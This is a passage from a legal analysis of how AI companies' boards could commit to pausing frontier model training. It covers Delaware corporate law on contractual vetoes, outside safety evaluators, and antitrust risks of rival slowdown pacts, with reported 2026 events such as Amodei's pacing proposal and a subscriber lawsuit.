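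That is one episode, and Altman's supporters had reasons beyond profit because the board never explained its decision well. The argument still matters for listed companies, because a halt could fail without a court overturning it if the engineers left for a rival. Hart and Zingales's original version fits Microsoft better than Alphabet or Meta, since a bidder or activist could win at Microsoft. They list stock with unequal votes among the defences against drift, and Alphabet and Meta already have it. It would protect a safety promise from outside shareholders, but the promise would depend on the founders continuing to believe in it.

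### Giving an outsider the power to refuse

The board can also sign a contract. Ordinary contracts often restrict boards, as when a lender forbids a company to borrow more, and courts enforce them. Delaware courts are more suspicious when a contract gives an outsider some of the board's power to decide.

In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the board of NCS, an insolvent pharmacy company, agreed to a merger and promised to put it to a shareholder vote whatever happened. Two shareholders who held most of the votes promised to vote for it. After Omnicare offered more money, the Delaware Supreme Court blocked the first deal by three votes to two, because the directors had left themselves no way out if their duties to the other shareholders required one. *Omnicare* concerned a merger, and many lawyers think it went too far, but a shareholder could use it by analogy to attack a company's promise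 never to train another frontier model if the promise had no exception for changed circumstances. An exception for whatever the directors' duties require would answer the objection, but it would also let the directors resume almost whenever they thought fit.

*Moelis* raised the broader problem of how far a contract can restrict a board. The investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed with its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board needed his approval for 18 kinds of decision. In February 2024 Laster ruled that these terms violated section 141(a) because restrictions that large belonged in the charter. The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which lets a company promise current or prospective shareholders, in return for something the board considers adequate, that it will not do certain things without their approval. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed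 Laster's ruling because the suit was filed too late.

A safety foundation could buy some Alphabet stock, and under section 122(18) Alphabet could promise not to resume a paused training run without the foundation's consent. The board could sign this contract without a shareholder vote, and replacing the directors would not end it. If Alphabet resumed anyway, the foundation could ask a court to enforce the contract. The weak point is that section 122(18) leaves directors' fiduciary duties intact, so a shareholder could sue directors who signed without believing that the veto served Alphabet. The contract also cannot override the charter, so a founder with enough votes might try to escape it by amending the charter. No court is known to have ruled on a veto of this kind.

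An outside evaluator who has access but no power to order a halt raises few of these difficulties. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed this in his essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to it. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of the essay by the law firm Holland & Knight, the evaluators would have much the same access to systems and training as employees, would report incidents as they happened, and would resemble the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. Their reports would give directors specific warnings, and directors who ignored them could be liable for breaching the duty of oversight. Publishing the reports would also make it harder for a company to resume work quietly.

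### Agreeing with rivals

A company that stops alone may remove little of the danger, so a promise to stop would be worth most if its rivals made it too. But an agreement between rivals is also the kind of promise most likely to be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

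Amodei suggested that AI companies in democratic countries might agree on checkpoints, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass specific safety tests before its developer continued. He also suggested limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a pact as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would probably not save it if the court saw only the restriction. Companies would be legally safer if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. A 1984 statute, since expanded, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and spares companies that notify the government from triple damages. The statute does not clearly cover an agreement to slow down.

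The rule of reason might not help much either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The US Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and any change to that policy is for Congress to make. AI companies would similarly claim that competition makes their product unsafe. They could try to distinguish the case by saying they had agreed on a safety standard, not on price, and that customers want models that stay under control. That argument is respectable, but a board could not rely on it with much confidence.

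The subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 are testing a weaker version of this claim, because nobody has produced a signed pact. The Associated Press reported the plaintiffs' theory that the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, each publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behaviour by competitors does not prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs need facts suggesting that the companies made one. Endorsing an essay is well short of agreeing on dates or limits. Alphabet's directors still have more reason to worry than Meta's or Microsoft's, because a pause at Google in the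 months after the endorsements would fit the plaintiffs' account. If Google did pause, they would want minutes showing that it had decided by itself, for its own reasons.

Directors who knowingly approved an illegal pact would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made illegal AI deal* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. These suspicions are reasonable, because a joint slowdown could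 protect the leaders' profits as well as the public. Without an exemption from Congress, even companies with good motives would be taking a legal risk by agreeing to slow down.

Companies can still slow down without an agreement with rivals, as Anthropic did on 30 November. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety work was not good enough by then. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on later ones. It remains free to reverse the decision.
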